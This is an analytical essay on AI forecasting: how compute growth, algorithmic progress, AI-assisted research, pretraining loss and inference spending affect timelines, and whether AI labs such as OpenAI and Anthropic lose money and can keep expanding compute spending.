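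The next table applies the same idea to the invented lab, whose compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year.

| What happens to algorithmic progress | Compute grew 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | Compute grew 2-fold, algorithms 7.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| It continues as before | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Half of it slows in proportion to compute | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |
| All of it slows in proportion to compute | 10.1 years | 4.4 years |

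If progress depends fully on compute, the wait in the first account nearly quadruples, from 2.6 years to 10.1. The wait changes less in the second account because compute growth slows less, from twofold to 1.5-fold rather than from fivefold to 1.5-fold. The more progress depends on compute, the more it matters how fast compute was growing before the slowdown.

For algorithmic progress, the relevant compute is the whole R&D budget. Final training runs may grow slowly while research budgets grow quickly, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at final runs would wrongly conclude that algorithms were improving without added compute.

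There is decent evidence that research needs compute. The need to run experiments apparently kept OpenAI from applying its new reasoning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and methods that work only in large runs are hard to discover in small ones. But the main statistical argument for this is weak. Compute, algorithms and the number of researchers all grew together for years, so the historical record can't show what would happen if only one of them slowed.

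Patel and Han's experiment is weak evidence for the opposite view. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes one H100 about 11 hours at 25 percent utilization and costs roughly $22, and even runs that small show gains from better data. But the runs only measured improvements that others had already made, sometimes with far more compute.

### Research that AI does

The strongest recent evidence for algorithmic progress without a matching rise in compute is that AI now does part of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI,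 which is consistent with taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7).

Their own model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November, even under the most aggressive settings anyone in the group had used in August. All of them now think that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

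| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup per point of benchmark ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

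The last four methods extend observed trends and have no separate entry for compute. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year while those trends formed, so extending them implicitly assumes that spending will keep growing at roughly that rate. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they expected training compute growth to slow. If it does, and research depends on compute, the dates in the table are too early, though they may still hold if AI labor can partly replace experiments. METR's estimate also covers only one company and is a judgment with a wide range.

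If effective compute were growing 15-fold a year, a 1.7-fold speedup would shorten the time to a thousandfold gain from roughly 2.6 years to 1.5. A sixfold error in the level has about as large an effect.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which contains a record that is partly independent of compute estimates. Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should track *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, which is the model's average surprise at each next token. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

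In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to Pachocki's log-perplexity figures for 13 models. OpenAI had tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

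The scores fell less evenly than the slow line suggests. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That single drop of 0.08 is as large as the slow line's entire decline over three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

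The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the sudden improvement has an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break, while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next big improvement followed five or six months later, which leaves time for larger runs of three or four months each on chips that OpenAI already had. gw thinks other explanations have to do better than this one, and that METR should have included it.

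Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurements. OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects a per-token average. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. The token change came in 2024, so on its own it shouldn't produce a break in 2026.

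Each explanation implies a different forecast. Overfeed.news reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

| Assumed trend | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70–0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace since February 2026 continues | 0.156 | 5–6 months |
| Average since GPT-4, as if the stall and the catch-up were one trend | About 0.043 | 1.4–1.9 years |
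| The pace before 2026 returns | 0.022 | 2.7–3.6 years |

The middle row assumes that OpenAI had reached 0.76 about three and a half years after GPT-4's release. If gw is right, this row is the best of the three, because a lab can use up two years of stored research only once. The pace it implies may still be too slow if AI is now speeding up the research.

We can't tell from the record how much algorithms contributed. Loss falls when a lab uses more compute, better methods or better data, and as far as outsiders can judge, Pachocki's series shows the combined result. To separate these contributions, they would need the compute used for each of the 13 models, a figure that has become scarce. The history suggests that algorithmic progress can accumulate while final training runs stay the same size. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing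 proposal*, warn that this could happen again under an agreed limit on perplexity. A lab could accumulate unused methods and then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted. A forecaster who fits a trend to data from such a pause will predict too late a date for the next advance.

### Adding inference to a training forecast

Improvements in pretraining loss and in scores on tests of ability have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. OpenAI's pretraining was hardly improving then. In 2026 it improved quickly, but according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news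 report, the Epoch index and another index, MCI, show no similar speedup. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers suggested in a December note that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Forecasts based on training compute alone assume that a model's ability is fixed once training ends. A reasoning model can do better by generating more text before it answers, so its score also depends on how much inference a developer or customer pays for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes that happened within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to say which caused the acceleration: more inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. A fourth measure of capabilities, based on coding puzzles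 that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Leaving out inference makes algorithmic progress look too fast. In the invented case of 15-fold growth, suppose training compute grew by a factor of 5, better methods added a factor of 2, and spending more on each answer added a factor of 1.5. An analyst who ignores inference will attribute a threefold gain to algorithms. If customers then stop paying for longer answers and growth in training compute falls to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute will grow threefold a year, and a thousandfold gain will take 6.3 years instead of the 4.6 the analyst expects.

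How much of recent progress depended on inference spending is disputed. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that it was not the main cause. A commenter there suggested checking whether the cost of running a model on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If the time horizon doubles every five months and the cost every three, then after a year the tasks are about 5 times as long and cost 16 times as much, so each hour of work costs about three times as much, which can't continue for many years. If both double every five months, each hour of work costs the same, and the growth could continue for as long as customers have longer tasks to pay for.

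Reinforcement learning may provide a different kind of one-time gain. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that time horizons grew faster because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, and that this brought the longer-term trend forward by less than a year in total. When reinforcement learning uses 1 unit of compute for every 100 of pretraining, a lab can increase it a hundredfold and only double the compute for the whole run. Another tenfold increase makes the run 5.5 times as large, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the lab's budget.

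Post-training still seems to account for a large part of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models of equal perplexity and finds that their scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. A forecast that tracks only pretraining would therefore miss about half of the improvement. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading labs' closed models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher.

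Inference also competes with research for the same chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Suppose a lab's total compute grows fourfold in a year, but the share left for R&D falls from 60 to 40 percent. R&D compute then grows only 2.7-fold. If the share stays at 40 percent afterwards, R&D compute stays about three and a half months behind a forecast based on total compute. If customers take a larger share every year, the forecast also overstates the growth rate of R&D compute.

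Some inference adds to research instead of competing with it. In AI 2027, the leading company uses 6 percent of its compute in late 2027, about a million H100e, to run 600,000 copies of an AI researcher. Dean kept this share low because additional AI researchers would only wait for chips to run their experiments. If a real lab reaches that point, its research will depend on how it divides its chips between AI researchers and their experiments, and forecasters won't be able to work out that split from the size of its final training run or its total compute bill.

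## Judging whether AI labs lose money

Forecasts that extend the growth of compute assume that somebody will keep paying for it. Some critics of the industry doubt this. They think the labs lose money on what they sell, so that each new customer adds to the losses, and that the labs will have to stop building larger models once investors tire of covering those losses.

The best-known of these critics is Ed Zitron, a writer and public relations consultant. He argued in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* (Where's Your Ed At, 2025) that the average user costs far more in computing than they pay each month, and he extended the argument to every AI service in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* (Where's Your Ed At, 2026). *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (Naked Capitalism, 2025) contrasted AI, which it argued is expensive both to build and to run, with railroads, which are expensive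 to build but cost very little per passenger. After OpenAI's accounts leaked in June 2026, *How unprofitable is AI really* (Prof G Media, 2026) called the company's losses unsustainable.

The argument runs together three claims:

1. A lab sells each answer for less than it costs to produce.
2. A model earns less while it is on sale than the lab spent developing it.
3. The company spends more than it earns in a given year.

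A lab that loses money on every answer also loses money overall, but a lab can make money on every answer and still lose money on every model, or make money on every model and still lose money every year. In Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, Garrison Lovely explains that a company that loses money on each customer goes bankrupt faster as it grows, while one that earns something on each customer can eventually cover very large fixed costs.

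### What customers pay and what their answers cost

The best evidence against the first claim comes from Zitron himself, who published the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
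| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

The first two lines give a gross margin of 28 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. In November 2025, Zitron said on a podcast that inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue. That would have been $26 billion to $39 billion, in a year when all of OpenAI's expenses came to $34 billion. The accounts also show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6.0 billion for cost of revenue, which contradicts Naked Capitalism's belief that inference had cost far more than training.

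Zitron's defenders reply that OpenAI may have recorded the computing for free users as marketing. The Information reported that OpenAI includes it in the cost of revenue, but researchers at Epoch AI suspected that some of it was in the marketing budget. Even if all $5.73 billion of sales and marketing spending was for inference, serving all users would have cost $13.23 billion, about 1 percent more than customers paid. The first claim is therefore wrong about OpenAI in 2025 on any likely reading of the accounts.

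Anthropic lost money on its sales in 2024. Its gross margin that year was minus 94 percent, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), so it spent $1.94 to earn each dollar. In each of the first three quarters of 2026, its revenue exceeded its total spending on compute, including compute for research.

These are averages, and a lab can still lose money on some customers. In 2025 a developer told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude had bought usage that would have cost $6,000 at Anthropic's pay-per-use prices. If those prices carried a 40 percent margin, serving the developer cost Anthropic $3,600 a month. Even at an 85 percent margin, it would have cost $900. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kantrowitz that the company was not losing money on subscriptions and had just tightened the limits for heavy users.

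Prices for open models also suggest that labs charge more than it costs to run their models. The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which independent companies sell for about $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. The leading labs charge $2 to $5 for input and $12 to $25 for output, for models that score only somewhat better. The American models are probably much larger, which weakens the comparison. One commenter estimated that the biggest of them cost 20 to 100 times as much per output token as DeepSeek's. But the same commenter estimated that input for such a model costs about $1 per million tokens, when Anthropic was charging $5 for Opus 4.7.

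### Each model as a separate venture

Amodei accepts the third claim and rejects the second. In the July 2025 interview with Kantrowitz (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025), he proposed treating each model as a separate venture. He illustrated this with invented numbers, which he said were not Anthropic's. A model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third.

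| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1,000 million | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2,000 million | $10,000 million | −$8,000 million |
| 2026, if costs stop growing | $20,000 million | $10,000 million | +$10,000 million |
| 2026, if costs grow tenfold again | $20,000 million | $100,000 million | −$80,000 million |

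Every model earns twice what it cost, yet the company's losses grow tenfold a year for as long as its spending does. In the first year that costs stop growing, the company makes $10 billion, more than all its earlier losses combined. The result in any year follows from how fast costs grow:

*company's result = spending on the next model × (2 ÷ growth in costs − 1)*

If costs grow tenfold, the company loses 80 cents for each dollar it spends on the next model. If they triple, it loses 33 cents, and if they double, it breaks even. A large yearly loss is therefore weak evidence that the models are unprofitable.

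The example leaves out the cost of running the models, which makes them look more profitable than they are. At the 40 percent gross margin that Anthropic projected for 2025, $200 million of sales would leave only $80 million to cover the $100 million development cost. To break even, a model would need sales of 2.5 times its development cost at that margin, or about 1.2 times at an 85 percent margin.

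Amodei included this cost when he returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This time a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. The lab still loses $7 billion in the year of those sales, because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

### When a model doesn't sell for long enough

In Amodei's 2025 example, every model is on sale for a full year. If revenue comes in evenly, a model that cost $100 million earns that back in six months. If a better model replaces it after four months, it has earned only $67 million. A lab whose models all last four months loses a third of what it spends on each one, however large the models are, and the losses continue even after costs stop growing.

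Patel argues that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, adds that open models shorten the period in which a lab can charge high prices. Amodei answers that few companies can afford to compete, as in cloud computing, and that AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do. He expects three or four firms to make modest profits.

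Models could also stop improving. Amodei expects that a lab would then take a single large loss and return to its earlier size. If the $10 billion model in his example turned out no better than the $1 billion one, revenue would stay at $2 billion a year, and the company would have lost $8.9 billion in total by the end of 2025. Earning that back would take about four and a half years, even with no running costs and no further research. However, in *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped, because many potential customers have yet to start using AI.

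### What counts as the cost of a model

The example also depends on what "the cost of the model" includes. Amodei refers to the cost of training it. If that means only the final run, Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI implies about $1 billion of research computing for a $100 million model. Sales of $200 million would be twice the cost of the final run but only a fifth of the cost of the research computing.

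Counting researchers' pay widens the gap between research spending and the cost of final training runs. OpenAI's audited research and development expense for 2024 was $7.81 billion, about 16 times the estimated cost of its final runs.

Counting all of a lab's research as part of one model's cost overstates that cost, because some of the experiments will help later models. But a lab can't keep producing models without paying for experiments, so testing the second claim requires a broad measure of cost. The cost of the final run alone is the right figure for a narrower question, such as whether it was worth training a model whose design the lab had already worked out.

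### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, applied both kinds of measure to GPT-5. They studied the 127 days when it was OpenAI's flagship model, from its release on August 7, 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI doesn't report revenue for each model, so they counted all the company's sales in that period, including sales of older models.

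Revenue was about $6 billion. Running the models for free and paying users cost about $4 billion. The researchers also counted about $1 billion for staff who worked on products rather than research, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for offices, lawyers and administration.

For development, they counted all of OpenAI's R&D spending between the release of o3, its previous reasoning model, in April and the release of GPT-5 in August. They estimated this at about $5 billion. The table shows the result under several definitions of cost. The second row, which is not from the study, uses the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5, $370 million, as a likely upper limit for GPT-5's final training run.

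| Costs counted against $6 billion of revenue | Result |
|---|---|
| Running the models | +$2 billion |
| Running the models and GPT-5's final run | About +$1.6 billion |
| Running the models, staff, marketing and administration | About −$0.3 billion |
| The same, plus the 20 percent of revenue owed to Microsoft | About −$1.5 billion |
| Running the models and four months of R&D | About −$3 billion |
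| All operating costs and R&D, without Microsoft's share | About −$5 billion |

GPT-5 earned back the cost of its final training run several times over, but not the cost of the research before it. Sevilla and colleagues estimate a gross margin of 30 percent (90 percent interval 25 to 45 percent) and an operating margin before R&D of about minus 5 percent (interval minus 30 to plus 10 percent).

The leaked accounts came out three months after the researchers last revised their estimates, and mostly match them. Excluding R&D, OpenAI's operating margin for all of 2025 was minus 13 percent, which is inside the estimated interval. The audited gross margin was 43 percent, near the top of the estimated range. Using that margin would raise the estimated gross profit on GPT-5's sales to about $2.6 billion.

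The $5 billion for development is also about right, though partly by luck. The researchers assigned 35 percent of the year's R&D to the period between April and August. That period was 31 percent of the year, and spending was below its yearly average for most of it, so at their assumed growth rate its share should have been about 29 percent. But they put the year's R&D at $15 billion, and the audited figure was $19.2 billion. Twenty-nine percent of that is $5.5 billion, so the loss after R&D is still about $3 billion.

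The choice of which research to count matters more than these corrections. Earlier models such as o1 probably contributed to GPT-5, and counting that work would raise its cost, while some of the work in those four months will help GPT-6. The researchers also tried adding GPT-5.2 to the group. By the end of February 2026, the models together had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in development costs. Three more months of sales might have closed the gap.

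For OpenAI in 2025, the second claim is probably true if development includes the surrounding research. The study doesn't show that the same is true of other labs or later years. It covers one company, and competition shortened GPT-5's time on sale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

### Anthropic's three quarters

Anthropic's results for 2026 look very different. The table combines quarterly revenue and compute figures from its filing with the operating results that Strauss and O'Reilly report. Other expenses are calculated from the remaining columns.

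| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | +$974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | −$567 million |

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter. It had projected $559 million, according to Futurum Group, and did better because revenue grew 144 percent from the previous quarter while compute costs grew 64 percent. In the third quarter, compute costs grew 77 percent and revenue only 47 percent.

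The third-quarter loss came mainly from the $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and from a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity with company shares. The charge used no cash and was unrelated to selling AI. Without it, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

That charge can also make a good forecast look bad. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, July 2026) predicted a profit that the published operating result seems to contradict, but the result before the donation charge is above the paper's threshold. Prof G Media predicted that Anthropic's profit would not last, because it depended on a temporary discount from SpaceX. Anthropic did return to a loss, but Prof G Media had also guessed that its compute cost $11 billion in 2025, when the real figure was about $7.3 billion.

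Amodei's general explanation for such swings is that labs order computing a year or two before they know how many customers they will have. In an example he gave Patel, a lab pays $100 billion a year for computing and earns $3 for every dollar of computing that serves customers. If customers use half of the computing, the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If they use a third, it breaks even, and if they use a quarter, it loses $25 billion but has more computing left for research. Amodei concludes that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a lab that underestimates demand may still lose the profit if it then buys extra computing at short notice.

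The quarterly figures also provide a rough test of the second claim. If Anthropic's gross margin was 85 percent, it had $14.5 billion left from its third-quarter sales after serving customers. It had spent about $8.9 billion in the second quarter on everything else, including research, pay and marketing. If the margin was 60 percent, it had $10.2 billion left and had spent $6.0 billion. In both cases, third-quarter sales covered the previous quarter's development costs. The test assumes that research pays off within about three months, whereas the GPT-5 study assumed four months. On that basis, the second claim is false for Anthropic in 2026, mainly because its revenue grew so quickly.

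The third claim is technically true of Anthropic for the first nine months of 2026, when it had an operating loss of $1.3 billion. But it earned $2.4 billion in interest on its cash and investments, more than enough to cover the loss. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

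Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion is a poor guide to whether its operations lose money, because $94.3 billion of it arose from a rise in the company's valuation. Anthropic owed shares to investors who had lent it money, and accounting rules treat the higher value of those shares as a loss.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's headline loss has a similar problem. Zitron reported a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, which excludes $21.8 billion that OpenAI attributed to other owners. The full net loss of $60.35 billion includes a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' rights to shares. The operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better measure of the business.

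A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told the Financial Times that the true loss was $8 billion. Prof G Media dismissed this, arguing that the recurring loss could not be less than the operating loss. The $8 billion and the operating loss probably measure different things, since an operating loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. OpenAI awarded its staff about $6 billion of shares in 2025. Subtracting that from the operating loss still leaves about $15 billion, so either other large costs also used no cash that year or the $8 billion is too low.

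The third claim is true of OpenAI on any of these figures, and the company expects to keep losing money. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives projections that OpenAI will use up $25 billion to $27 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion to $63 billion in 2027. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026. Its operating loss per dollar of revenue did fall, from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025.

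Since the accounts leaked, some critics have changed their argument and now say that models lose their value so quickly that a lab should count research as a cost of serving customers. By that measure, OpenAI spent $2.04 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $2.83 in 2024. This is a fair way to describe a lab that has to keep up with its rivals, but it is a version of the second claim and doesn't mean that each new customer adds to the losses.

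Whether a lab loses money on answering users or on research affects what would happen if investors stopped funding it. A lab that lost money on every answer would have to raise prices sharply or close. OpenAI's accounts suggest that it could survive by cutting research, since without R&D it would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025, less than a third of its marketing budget. If it were the only lab to cut research, its customers would leave for better models. If every lab ran short of money at once, no better models would appear for a while, so existing ones would stay on sale longer and have more time to earn back their cost. Training compute would grow more slowly and so AI would improve more slowly, but people could keep using the models they already had.

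## Judging how long spending on AI computing can grow

A lab that makes money on its customers can still become unable to keep expanding its computing, because somebody has to pay for more chips every year. People who argue that spending growth must soon stop often extend a cost trend until it reaches a sum that looks too large to pay, such as $1 trillion a year. The stopping date they predict depends mostly on which cost they extend.

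| Series | Starting point | Growth per year | Years to $1 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest final training run | $0.5 billion (Grok 4, July 2025) | 2.4-fold | 8.7 | Early 2034 |
| Anthropic's compute bill | $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | 4-fold | 2.3 | End of 2028 |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | $770 billion (2026) | 1.7-fold | 0.5 | Around the start of 2027 |

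Cottier and colleagues measured the growth rate in the first row, and the second row comes from Epoch AI. The third comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which adds up cash purchases and new finance leases at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

None of these dates is a limit. The trend toward a $1 trillion training run could continue for years without anyone spending more in total, because Grok 4's training run cost $0.5 billion, about 1 percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. If a lab's annual compute spending stayed at $40 billion, the cost of its largest run could grow 2.4-fold a year for five years before it used the whole budget, but the lab would have to take chips from its experiments and customers.

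Growth in the lab bill, by contrast, has to slow well before the bill reaches $1 trillion a year. At the invented lab's rent of $3 billion a year for a $10 billion data center, that bill would rent $3.3 trillion of data centers. The investment company Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the large cloud companies spending $3.7 trillion from 2024 to 2028. Anthropic alone would be renting the equivalent of nine-tenths of those five years of spending.

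Capital spending will pass $1 trillion a year soon, but reaching that level won't by itself stop growth. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of spending by four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Forecasts differ widely after that. Growth of 1.7-fold a year would bring spending to $6.4 trillion in 2030, while the analysts' consensus in Vanguard's chart stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

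The trend has predicted spending better than analysts have so far. Epoch AI extended it to project $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the actual figure at $156.1 billion. Analysts' forecasts for the whole of 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Their forecast of flat spending after 2027 may also be too low.

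### How much room the leading labs have left

Cost limits the growth of AI computing when the people who have to pay can't or won't. When the labs reach that limit depends partly on how many of the world's chips other companies still hold.

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. As long as others hold most of the chips, the two labs can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share. In You's illustration, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples:

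*share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ*

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's stock of chips, which depends on capital spending.

The date is sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. You warns that one or two years of data are too few to establish either trend. In November, Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the table includes that rate too. The last row uses the five labs' combined share of 38 percent.

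| Labs | Starting share | Labs' growth | World's growth | Years to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 20% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 15% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 5.8 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 20% | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 20% | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 9.7 |
| Five largest labs | 38% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 |

The labs will probably struggle to gain more share long before they hold 80 percent. You notes that long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, although Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows that a lab can sometimes take over a site built for someone else. Google and Meta also have good reason to keep the chips they use to choose posts and ads, since those chips could plausibly add tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta's revenue. If the two leading labs can get no more than half of the world's computing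 power, they would reach that limit in 3.2 years at You's growth rates, or early 2029.

They could keep quadrupling after that only if the world's chip purchases quadrupled each year too. A dollar buys 30 to 49 percent more computing each year, so capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth to a quarter of today's world output. This is why You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up growth across the whole economy.

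### What flat spending would still buy

In You's view, AI progress is unlikely to stop abruptly when the labs can no longer increase their spending on computing. Chips keep working for years, so a constant budget keeps adding to the stock, and each year's chips are better than the last.

Suppose chip buyers spend the same amount every year from 2026 on, and that their 2026 spending buys 33 million H100e, based on the growth in sales. Suppose also that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year and that no chips are taken out of use.

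| Year | H100e bought | Stock at year's end | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 43 million | 96 million | 1.8-fold |
| 2028 | 56 million | 152 million | 1.6-fold |
| 2029 | 73 million | 224 million | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | 94 million | 318 million | 1.4-fold |

The stock of computing grows sixfold in four years on a flat budget, compared with 27-fold if spending grew 70 percent a year. On the flat budget, the computing of a lab with a constant share of the chips would grow about 1.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier to estimate how far a slowdown delays a given ability.

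Replacement would eventually take up much of a flat budget. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expects processors and servers to make up about 60 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 43 percent in 2022. If those machines last six years, after six years of flat spending all the money for them goes to replacing old ones. But at 30 percent improvement a year, each replacement does almost five times as much computing as the old one.

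### Capital spending against AI revenue

Another argument is that AI companies earn far too little to justify what the cloud companies are building. David Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, has compared spending on AI data centers with the industry's revenue since 2023. The gap, $1.5 trillion in the title, was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. Cahn now puts the total revenue needed since ChatGPT's launch at $3 trillion.

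Setting a year's capital spending directly against a year's revenue exaggerates the gap, because the revenue has several years to pay for the equipment. Suppose the $770 billion spent in 2026 lasts five years and costs 5 percent a year in interest, and that 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is available to pay for it:

*($770 billion ÷ 5 + $770 billion × 0.05) ÷ 0.60 ≈ $320 billion a year*

That is still more than AI earns. You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a research firm, that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Revenue also has to cover earlier purchases, so the next table applies the same formula to everything the cloud companies have bought since 2024. It uses Vanguard's spending figures and drops each year's purchases after five years.

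| Year | Revenue needed | If revenue triples each year | If it doubles | If it grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.6 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.9 trillion | $5.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
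| 2030 | $2.2 trillion | $16.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $1.0 trillion |

Revenue can't keep tripling every year until 2030, but it would only have to do so until 2028 to close the gap. If it doubles every year, it catches up in 2030. If it grows 50 percent a year, it covers less than half of what is needed in 2030.

The table probably overstates the revenue that AI needs. Some of the spending has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, for example, only $51 billion went to its cloud business. The revenue side also leaves out what Google and Meta earn when AI improves their search results and ads.

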